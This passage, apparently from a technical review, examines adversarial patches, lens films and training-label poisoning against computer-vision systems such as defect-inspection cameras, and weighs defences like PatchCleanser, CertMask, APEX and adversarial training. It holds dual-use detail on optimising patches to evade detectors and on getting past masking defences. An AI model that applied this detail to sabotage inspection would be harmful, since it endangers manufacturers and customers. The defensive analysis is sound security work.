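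The researchers assumed that the attacker could read the detector and the control logic from the computers beside the robot, which are usually less protected than the robot itself. The attacker could stick a patch on the card but could not change any software. The patch had to lower the detector's "card" score on the card and raise it on the hand holding it. The effect also had to be steady, because the software ignores low-confidence detections and waits for a stable position. They therefore built the confidence threshold into the optimisation. They used 50 photographs of different cards, people and angles, and corrected the colours after scanning test prints.

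In 20 trials with this patch, the gripper closed on the person's hand 5 times (25%). In the other 15, it closed somewhere else and missed the card. A second, untargeted patch only had to make the arm miss the card, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials (90%). With so few trials, the true rates could be from about 11% to 47% for the hand and 70% to 97% for a miss. The paper also gives a combined success rate of 57.5%, but this averages results for two different aims and is a poor measure of either.

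The gripper sometimes missed even when the detector had drawn its box correctly around the card. Jia and colleagues suggest that the patch made the predicted position jump around, and that a delay between the camera and the gripper made the problem worse. A patch can therefore disrupt a machine even if the model's detections are correct in some frames, which would be more useful to a saboteur than to a dishonest supplier.

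The experiment included no trials with a plain sticker of the same size, so some of the misses may have come from covering part of the card. The patch was also easy for people to notice, as the researchers acknowledge.

An attack on position could still matter for inspection, because some stations have to find the part in the picture before cropping around it. If a patch shifted the crop to one side, a scratch could fall outside it and never reach the defect model. A fixture that holds every part in the same place avoids this problem by letting the software use the same crop each time.

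### Stickers on packaged goods

An automatic check-out photographs a shopper's items and adds up the bill without scanning barcodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied attacks on these systems in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, partly because groceries already carry tags and stickers, so an extra one attracts little attention.

Their patch covered about 0.4% of the picture. They started the optimisation from a texture taken from pictures that were difficult for the model, instead of from a blank or random pattern. They optimised the patch mainly on synthetic pictures, each computed so that the model would give one product a high score, which reduced the number of photographs they needed. In digital tests on a ResNet-152 network trained on 200 products, the patch reduced accuracy to 5.42%, while patches made with three earlier methods left accuracy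 at 20% to 39%. Starting the same procedure from a white square left accuracy at 17.67%, so the starting texture mattered a great deal.

For the physical test, the team photographed four products from five angles and four distances, between 0.3 and 1 metre, which made 80 pictures. They then printed the patches on an office laser printer, stuck them on the products and photographed them again. They tested the pictures on Taobao and JD, two large Chinese shopping platforms:

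| Platform | Correct without the patch | Correct with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao | 100% | 56.25% |
| JD | 95% | 55% |

One platform identified a patched carton of milk as decorations and a patched plastic cup as aluminium foil. The researchers computed the patches on their own network without access to either platform's model, so this is some of the best evidence that a printed patch can work on an unknown commercial system. However, it comes from only four products, and the photographs included no plain sticker as a control.

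The researchers used the two platforms as substitutes for shop tills and did not test a working check-out. The patches changed the results for the researchers' own photographs but did not affect the service for other users. The attack was also untargeted, so it did not control which wrong product the system returned, whereas a thief would need it to return a cheaper one.

This result is most relevant to factory stations that check whether the right component or package is present, since hiding a defect is a different task.

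### Stickers on the lens

Both of these attacks need a patch on every object. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put a single transparent film on the camera lens instead. They assumed the attacker could reach the lens, for example through the supply chain.

A film on the lens is far out of focus, so fine detail in the pattern would disappear. The researchers used a few blurry coloured ovals and modelled their effect on each pixel as:

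new value = (1 − α) · original value + α · oval colour

Here α is the opacity, which was at most 0.4 in the main tests. An oval tints whatever lies behind it and reduces contrast. A scratch that is 40 levels darker than the metal around it is only 24 levels darker behind an oval with an opacity of 0.4.

The optimisation adjusted the position, size, slant and colour of each oval. Its objective rewarded the film for hiding stop signs and penalised it for disturbing the detection of other objects. The team then printed the film, put it on a webcam and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. They counted how many objects YOLOv5 missed, out of those it had found with nothing on the lens:

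| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

The computed pattern hid about 22 percentage points more stop signs than random ovals did, but only 2 points more of the other objects. Plain films hid even more signs, but they also hid nearly everything else, which an operator would notice quickly. Because the test filmed a screen, it left out most of the changes in light and depth that occur on a road.

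*Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) later described a simpler film, a coloured strip with just four settings (position, colour, width and transparency). An attacker can choose these settings without knowing how the model works.

A lens film on an inspection line would leave the parts untouched, so the customer would find nothing unusual on them except the scratches. But if 2% of parts had scratches and the film hid 42% of them, the reject rate would fall to about 1.2%, and staff who track it might question the drop. With an anomaly detector, the film would also tint the images of good parts, which could raise their anomaly scores unless the film was already on the lens when the manufacturer took the training pictures.

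### Incidents and advisories

None of the records below documents an adversarial patch used against a working inspection line. They cover only part of what is public, so a case could exist elsewhere.

ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, has an entry called *Physical Countermeasures* that covers adversarial patterns on stickers and T-shirts. According to PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the catalogue's data, the entry has one case study, a 2020 exercise in which MITRE's own staff attacked a commercial face-identification service. They used valid accounts and other ordinary hacking methods alongside the physical attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from ATLAS and found that academics had carried out some of the "real-world" attacks without malice,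 and that it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in earnest.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three of the five were evasion attacks, and no respondent described a printed pattern. One of the three involved job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and the other two were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles that the respondents doubted were intentional.

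That is weak evidence about factories, because only about eight respondents gave computer vision as their organisation's field. Even if those eight were a random sample, finding no attacks among them would be compatible with up to 31% of such organisations having suffered one.

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, is much larger, with 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the database draws its incidents from news articles, and that outsiders cannot study reports that companies keep private. A successful patch on a part would be especially hard to find this way, because the inspection system would record the part as good and the only later sign might be a customer's complaint about a scratch.

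If a full search found no public cases, that would be good evidence against thousands of attacks but poor evidence against a few dozen. Suppose each attack had an independent 10% chance of becoming public. The chance that 28 attacks all stayed secret would then be about 5%. If each had only a 1% chance of becoming public, the same would be true of 298 attacks.

Security advisories document weaknesses in inspection cameras, but these are ordinary software faults. In September 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published *Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025), which covers a widely used family of industrial cameras. Nozomi Networks, the security company that found the nine flaws, reported that the manufacturer planned no fixes for the model Nozomi had tested. The flaws include a password built into the software, which an attacker on the local network could use,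 according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Cognex In-Sight Explorer and In-Sight Camera Firmware* (2025).

### Motive and cheaper kinds of fraud

Attackers usually have easier methods than a patch, which is the main reason to doubt that anyone would use one on a production line. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) makes this point about machine learning in general. The debate has gone further in network security, where models look for intruders. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who summed up their view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.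 On a metal part, the equivalent might be polishing out a scratch or painting over it.

A dishonest supplier can also falsify the paperwork, send hand-picked samples or alter the test records. In October 2017 Kobe Steel, a Japanese metals producer, admitted that employees had rewritten data in inspection certificates and that about 500 companies had received falsely certified products. This fraud required no knowledge of machine learning. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, seven of the practitioners who considered evasion attacks irrelevant to their work cited a lack of motive, and one of them wrote that "there would not be enough benefit to the actor".

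These easier frauds work best when the customer relies on the supplier's word. A false certificate does not get a scratched part past the customer's own camera, and hand-picked samples do not help if the camera photographs every part. Camera inspection could therefore make a patch more attractive by blocking the easier frauds. However, a camera that checks surfaces cannot stop a supplier from lying about the metal's strength, one of the properties that Kobe Steel's employees misreported.

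A fully automatic line may also have nobody to notice the patch before the part reaches the customer. A supplier has to compute a working design only once and can then print it on thousands of parts.

Some evidence suggests that one design can work on many products. Liu and colleagues computed a patch from half of the 200 products, and with that patch applied, ResNet-152 recognised only 7.23% of the products left out. The patches in *AdvScene* transferred poorly between objects of the same kind, but a design should be easier to reuse in a factory, where parts of one type are nearly identical.

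Reprinting also increases the risk of discovery. If each labelled part has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making someone ask what the label is for, the chance that nobody asks is about 37% after 1,000 parts and less than 1% after 5,000. Once someone works out the label's purpose, every other part with the same label is evidence against the supplier. A label that looks like a normal batch code would lower the risk.

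The argument for a motive is therefore strongest when the customer photographs every part, labels are normal, and no person looks at the parts afterwards. Even then, the supplier would need a printed patch that hides defects from that customer's model, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one.

### Poisoned training labels

An insider may do better to attack the training data. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026), a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and VTT, a Finnish research centre, calls data poisoning industry's most concerning machine-learning security risk. The researchers trained a popular object detector on pictures from steel manufacturing and poisoned the data by changing either the pictures or their labels. They wanted the detector to miss defects, misjudge their size or misclassify how critical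 they were.

Changing the labels on less than 12% of the training data could cause significant errors in the size and criticality of defects. Changing the pictures had little effect, even when the researchers altered more than half of those in a class.

The evidence that industry worries most about poisoning is weaker. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning and none chose physical adversarial examples. But the organisations were mainly in cybersecurity, healthcare and government, and one food processor was the closest to a manufacturer. The researchers suggest that physical attacks ranked low because the organisations had no physical products such as cars or drones.

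At least one case of label poisoning has been reported outside the laboratory. A respondent to the survey by Grosse and colleagues wrote that a partner company's employees who labeled training data felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work. The survey does not include the model's purpose. Factory inspectors asked to label defect pictures could have the same motive, and they would have direct access to the labels.

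## Tests of defences and what they require on an inspection line

Most defences against adversarial patches either cover the patch, find and remove it, or train the model to resist it. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single mechanism stops every attack. On an inspection line, a defence that hides or removes patches can do the same to small defects, because both are small areas that differ from their surroundings. None of the tests below used pictures of manufactured parts.

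### Certified masking

A black square that covers an entire patch stops it from affecting the model's output. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can try squares all over the picture and compare the outputs. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this idea in a certified defence that works with any image classifier.

The masks have to be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them covers the patch wherever it lies. For an image n pixels wide, a patch up to p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the spacing s and the mask width m are:

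s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 image is about 32 pixels wide. With k = 6, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 pixels wide, which gives 36 masks. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits entirely inside the next.

PatchCleanser then works as follows:

1. The model classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, the system returns that answer.
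2. If they disagree, the system takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the new answers match that copy's original answer, the system returns it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

The proof applies to pictures that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such a picture. One of the 36 copies hides the whole patch, so its answer is correct, and a unanimous answer must also be correct. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct answer. If the majority is wrong, the copy that hides the patch is in the minority, and it passes step 2 because a second mask does not change its answer.

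Checking this condition requires the true label, so engineers can certify labelled test pictures but not pictures of new parts on the line. For a new part, agreement across the masked copies shows only that the patch did not change the answer. If the model misclassifies the copy that hides the patch, the unanimous answer is also wrong.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without the defence. It certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the picture, up from 26.0% for the best earlier method. The defence took 672 milliseconds per picture, compared with 17 for the network alone. A faster setting with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified 44.3%.

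PatchCleanser's certification rate also depends on the patch's shape. In a sample of 500 pictures, it certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the pixels, but 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area. A factory would need certification against rectangles, because many batch labels are long and narrow.

### Later masking methods and a false certificate

*PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends this kind of defence to multi-label classifiers, still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for single-label classifiers. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported better results with a single round of masks. They use masks 48 pixels wide for a 2% patch and place them so that six of them cover each possible patch position. If the answers disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the system returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

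With the same type of network, CertMask certified 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the picture, 13.4 percentage points more than PatchCleanser. A likely reason is that a picture only has to remain recognisable under one 48-pixel mask instead of two 64-pixel masks.

The number of passes CertMask makes through the model grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of that number. However, CertMask needs more masks. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, covering every 2% patch six times takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser needs 36 passes when the model's predictions on the masked copies of a picture agree, and about 1,300 at worst. CertMask would therefore save passes on some pictures where the predictions disagree, but not on the good parts that make up most of a production run.

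The decision rule, as the paper describes it, also seems to leave a gap. A mask that covers most of a patch may disable it, so the correct class could appear seven times instead of six. The system would then return the majority answer, which could be the attacker's. Someone should check this before treating the certified figures as guarantees.

Both methods assume that one mask can cover the whole patch. In *DorPatch*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested patterns that break this assumption. These patterns spread over many parts of the picture and still work when a mask hides some of them. PatchCleanser could then return a wrong answer with full agreement in both rounds, and so appear to certify it. The proof is still valid, but it does not cover such patterns. Masks did disrupt separate stickers computed with the older RP2 method, so scattering the pattern was not enough alone.

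The equivalent on a manufactured part might be several labels or a texture printed across the surface. Either would be easier for a person to notice than one label, but a certificate from the software would not be evidence that the part was safe.

### When the defect is the small region

Masking relies on the true class still being recognisable when any small region is hidden. A dog is usually still recognisable in a photograph with a square missing, but a 64-pixel mask can completely cover a scratch 20 pixels wide. Xiang and colleagues found that certified accuracy was generally lower for small objects. They also noted that masks could change the meaning of a picture in some specialised tasks, and defect inspection is one of these.

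PatchCleanser can turn a correct rejection into a false accept without any attack. For example, a part may have a scratch but no patch, and the model may find the scratch whenever any of it is visible. Depending on the scratch's position, one, two or four of the 36 masks hide it completely. The model labels those copies "good" and the others "defective". PatchCleanser then adds second masks to a copy in which the scratch is hidden. The scratch stays hidden, so the model labels every new copy "good" and the system accepts the part.

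A simpler rule is to reject the part if any single-mask copy gets the answer "defective". The table compares the two rules, assuming that the patch works unless a mask covers it completely and that it lies far enough from the scratch for no single mask to hide both:

| Part | Answers for the 36 copies | PatchCleanser | Reject on any "defective" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, no patch | All "good" | Accepts | Accepts |
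| Scratched, no patch | 32 to 35 "defective", the rest "good" | Accepts | Rejects |
| Scratched, with a patch | At least one "defective", the rest "good" | Accepts | Rejects |

In the last row, PatchCleanser discards the correct minority answer because one of the second masks hides the scratch. The simpler rule needs only one copy in which the patch is hidden and the model recognises the scratch, and the attacker cannot influence that copy.

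The rule can still fail if the label is close to the scratch. Suppose a label covers columns 66 to 97 and rows 80 to 111, and a scratch covers columns 100 to 119 and rows 85 to 104. Only one of the 36 masks covers the whole label, and it also hides the scratch, so no copy shows the scratch without the patch.

Smaller, more closely spaced masks solve most of this problem. If masks 39 pixels wide are placed every 8 pixels, at least one fully covers any 32-pixel label and extends at most 7 pixels beyond it. A 20-pixel scratch beside the label therefore keeps at least 13 pixels of its width. Covering the whole picture takes 625 masks, or about 10 seconds at the 17 milliseconds per pass that Xiang and colleagues measured. If labels can appear only in a known area 60 pixels square, 16 masks are enough and the check takes about a quarter of a second.

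The cost of the rule is more false rejects, because every copy is another chance for the model to reject a good part. If the model wrongly rejects each copy with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a good part after N copies is 1 − (1 − f)^N:

| Error rate per copy | 16 copies | 36 copies | 625 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 3.5% | 46.5% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 30.4% | 99.8% |

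In practice, errors would overlap because the copies show the same part, so the actual effect should be smaller. However, a black square on bright metal may itself look like a defect, which would raise the error rate for every copy. Training on masked pictures can help. With one network, it raised the share of house-number pictures that PatchCleanser certified from 18.4% to 71.7%. When training on scratched parts, engineers have to keep the masks off the scratches, or the model will learn to label clean metal "defective".

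The rule does not stop a saboteur, who needs only one copy to be classified as defective. It also relies on PatchCleanser's assumption that one mask can cover the whole pattern.

Before using the rule, a manufacturer could calculate how well it would work on its own parts. For each picture of a defective part, software would check every position where a label could lie without covering the defect. The picture would pass if, for every position, at least one mask covers the label and still lets the model classify the part as defective. The share of pictures that pass would be a certified rejection rate for labels up to the chosen size. None of the masking studies reports this figure for defects.

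### Finding and removing patches

Other defences look for the patch, then black it out or fill in the area. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences using 94 patches and 94,000 pictures. Most of the tests were digital, and the main ones used patches meant to hide people from 11 detectors.

The table shows six of the defences. The scores are average precision in detecting people, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the detectors. The last column describes attackers who knew how the defence worked and designed patches to get past it.

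| Defence | What it looks for | With patches | Clean pictures | Against informed attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | 92.7 | |
| SAC | Areas that a trained network recognises as patches | 60.9 | 92.7 | Easily bypassed |
| PAD | Areas that do not match their surroundings | 76.1 | 91.4 | Largely unaffected |
| NutNet | Areas that a network reconstructs badly | 76.5 | 89.4 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
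| DIFFender | Areas that a diffusion model finds inconsistent | 56.2 | 86.6 | Less vulnerable than NutNet |
| LGS | Abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 86.6 | Vulnerable to smoother patches |
| Jedi | Areas with unusually high entropy, a measure of disorder | 58.9 | 87.9 | Relatively robust |

PAD may be less resistant to informed attackers than it appears. The researchers could not trace gradients through its large segmentation model, so they tried to make patches that blended in with their surroundings. A better search method might find patches that evade it. Jedi's resistance has a more convincing explanation, which is that reducing a patch's disorder also weakened its attack.

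PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for most lines. The pharmaceutical vial system that Ferrari and colleagues described has half a second to process 60 small images.

In tests with printed patches, the defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Most inspection cameras view parts from within that range. PAD lost its advantage because it often mistook people for patches and removed them, and the equivalent mistake in a factory would be to remove a defect.

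Wang, Ni and colleagues presented a newer system, APEX, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (USENIX Security, 2026). They designed it to work without training on known patches. It first runs the object detector with a confidence threshold of 0.1, instead of the usual 0.5 or more, and crops the picture around each possible detection. A small patch takes up more of the cropped picture, so it is easier to find.

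APEX then blurs the crop and measures how well each small block predicts its neighbours, because a patch usually has little statistical connection with what surrounds it. It combines this measure with a search for abrupt edges, and a segmentation model outlines the patch. Another network then fills the outlined area by extending the surrounding image into it.

Wang and colleagues tested APEX on patches from eight earlier attacks. Against the patches that most weakened YOLOv3, it raised the detector's mean average precision from 15.7% to 76.8%, compared with 60.2% for PAD. It outlined between 62% and 82% of patches accurately, depending on the attack. The attacks were not designed to get past APEX, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who knows its design.

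APEX would be risky as a repair step on an inspection line. Like an adversarial patch, a scratch on smooth metal has abrupt edges and little connection with its surroundings. If APEX outlined the scratch, it would fill the area with clean metal and pass the defect model a picture of a good part. Cao and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used a diffusion model to clean product pictures strongly enough to remove an attack.

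A manufacturer can avoid this danger by using patch detection only as an alarm. The defect model would still receive the original image, and a person would inspect the part if either system flagged it. A detector that misclassified a scratch as a patch would add some inspection time but would not let the scratch through.

### Training with patches

In adversarial training with patches, the model learns from pictures that contain patches designed to fool it. The objective puts one optimisation inside another:

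minimise over w: E over (x, y) of [ max over p, l of J( f_w(A(p, x, l)), y ) ]

Here w is the set of parameters of the model f, y is the correct label for picture x, and A pastes patch p onto the picture at position l. The inner step searches for the patch and position that cause the largest loss J, and the outer step adjusts w to reduce that loss. If the inner search takes 20 gradient steps per picture, training takes roughly 20 times as much computing. He and colleagues identify this extra computing as the main drawback and mention a method that needs less because it replaces the search with random changes.

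Adyolo, one of the 11 defences in the comparison, applies this idea to object detection by adding "patch" to the classes that a detector can report. Its training alternates between improving the patches and retraining the detector. This raised average precision on patched pictures from 30.7 to 63.1, with almost no loss on clean ones.

It coped less well with new kinds of patch. The researchers retrained Adyolo and SAC on their larger collection of patches, then tested them on two clothing patterns left out of the training:

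| Defence and pattern | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adyolo, cloak | 18.3 | 22.4 |
| Adyolo, T-shirt | 8.2 | 37.5 |
| SAC, cloak | 4.2 | 71.3 |
| SAC, T-shirt | 34.3 | 64.5 |

Training on more varied patches helped every time, but Adyolo still missed most people wearing either pattern. A factory that trained its model on one style of computed label should therefore not assume that the model would resist another.

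The supplementary material to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also covers patches that make a detector report a person who is not there. A saboteur's label could produce a false defect in a similar way. Adyolo made the problem slightly worse for most of the detectors tested, because it sometimes labelled the patch as a person. PAD and NutNet stopped these false detections completely.

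When training an inspection model, the choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of patches. If engineers put computed labels only on pictures of scratched parts, the model can learn that a label means "defective" and would then reject good parts with ordinary batch labels. Putting the same computed labels on good and scratched parts makes the label uninformative, so the model has to use the metal. The inspection studies that used adversarial training, such as the one by Rožanec and colleagues, trained against changes to the whole image, so adversarial training with patches remains untested on defect models.

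### Whether the patch would count as a defect

An anomaly detector trained only on unlabelled parts might reject a part because of the patch itself. The industrial detectors that did poorly in *AutoDetect* were tested on patches in everyday scenes, which vary far more than parts in a fixture.

One of them was PaDiM, which learns the normal range of features separately for each position in the picture. If each feature were a single number t, with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ at that position, its anomaly score would be:

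score = |t − μ| / σ

The score a patch receives depends heavily on the setting. In an invented example, the brightness at one position on a line with a good fixture averages 120, with a standard deviation of 3. A patch cell with a brightness of 180 would score 20, far outside the normal range. In a collection of everyday photographs, the same position might show sky, grass or a face, so even with the same average, the standard deviation might be 60 and the cell would score only 1.

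The experiment placed patches of 25 by 25 pixels at random in images of 320 by 320, covering about 0.6% of the area, and blended them in at 80% opacity. PaDiM's AUC was between 0.54 and 0.64 on three sets of photographs, little better than guessing. Because of memory limits, PaDiM could be trained on only 10% of the largest set.

The researchers' own detector, also called AutoDetect, had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.97 on the same three sets. It compresses and reconstructs each picture, then looks for the small area with the largest error. The patches were therefore detectable, even in varied scenes. PaDiM's failure is weak evidence of how it would perform on nearly identical parts.

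Some doubt remains because the patches in this experiment came from a study of data poisoning and were not designed to escape an anomaly detector. An attacker who knew the detector could try to compute a label that fooled the defect model and also looked normal. This would be hardest on bare parts and easiest on parts that already carry labels, especially if the printed numbers vary. The detector would then have to accept many different labels as normal, giving the attacker more patterns to choose from.

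A manufacturer could run an anomaly detector beside its defect classifier and accept only parts that pass both. An attacker would then need a label that fools both systems, which should be harder than fooling either one. If the two systems wrongly reject 1% and 2% of good parts, together they wrongly reject at most 3%. No study described here has tested this combination with a printed label on a real part.

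### Measures at the station

A manufacturer also controls the camera, the lamps and the handling of parts, which the owner of a road sign or a car does not. These measures could help even if the model itself remains easy to fool:

| Measure | How it could help | Tests against patches |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each part with a reference image | Unexpected print shows up as a difference | None described here |
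| Extra camera views | The patch has to work in every view that shows the defect | Printed patches on everyday objects often failed away from the planned view, but nobody tested an inspection station |
| Changing the lighting | A pattern computed for one lamp may fail under another | A printed patch failed under some colours of light in one indoor scene, but not as part of a defence |
| Non-optical tests | A printed pattern cannot fool a sensor that takes no picture | None described here |
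| People checking a sample of accepted parts | A person can see both the label and the scratch | None described here |
| Banning unexpected labels | The attacker has nowhere to put the pattern | None described here |

Reference comparison is simple when the fixture is accurate. Software subtracts a stored image of a good part from each new one and flags any large area of difference. If normal variation is about 3 grey levels, a label that differs by 40 is obvious. The method does not depend on recognising defects, so fooling the defect model does not help the attacker. Reference comparison works less well on castings, brushed metal and other surfaces that vary from part to part.

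Changing the lighting should work best if the attacker cannot predict it. A station could photograph each part under two lamps, choose the second lamp at random from several colours, and reject the part if the model finds a defect in either picture. An attacker who knew all the colours could still design a patch for them, but it would probably be weaker. The manufacturer would also have to check that the model still finds scratches under every lamp.

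Non-optical tests suit only some defects. In an eddy-current test, for example, a coil induces currents in a metal part, and a crack changes how they flow. A paper label does not conduct electricity, so its pattern cannot imitate sound metal, but its thickness moves the coil slightly farther from the surface, which can weaken the signal. The test also cannot detect stains or paint faults.

Manual sampling works even if every automatic check fails, but it takes time to find a problem. Suppose people check a random 1% of accepted parts and always notice a suspicious label. The chance of catching at least one of n labelled parts is 1 − 0.99^n, which reaches 95% at about 300 parts. If they notice the label only half the time, that takes about 600 parts. Sampling is therefore better at ending a long-running fraud than at stopping the first bad shipment. The sample has to come from accepted parts,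 because a successful patch gets the part accepted.

Applying batch labels after inspection instead of before it may be the cheapest measure. The line can then stop any part that reaches the camera with a label on it. Where parts need a label earlier, the manufacturer can fix the label's position and have the software replace that area with plain grey before the picture reaches the model. Nothing printed inside the area can then affect the model's answer. The model also can't find defects there, so the label must go on a surface that does not need inspection or that another camera checks before labelling.
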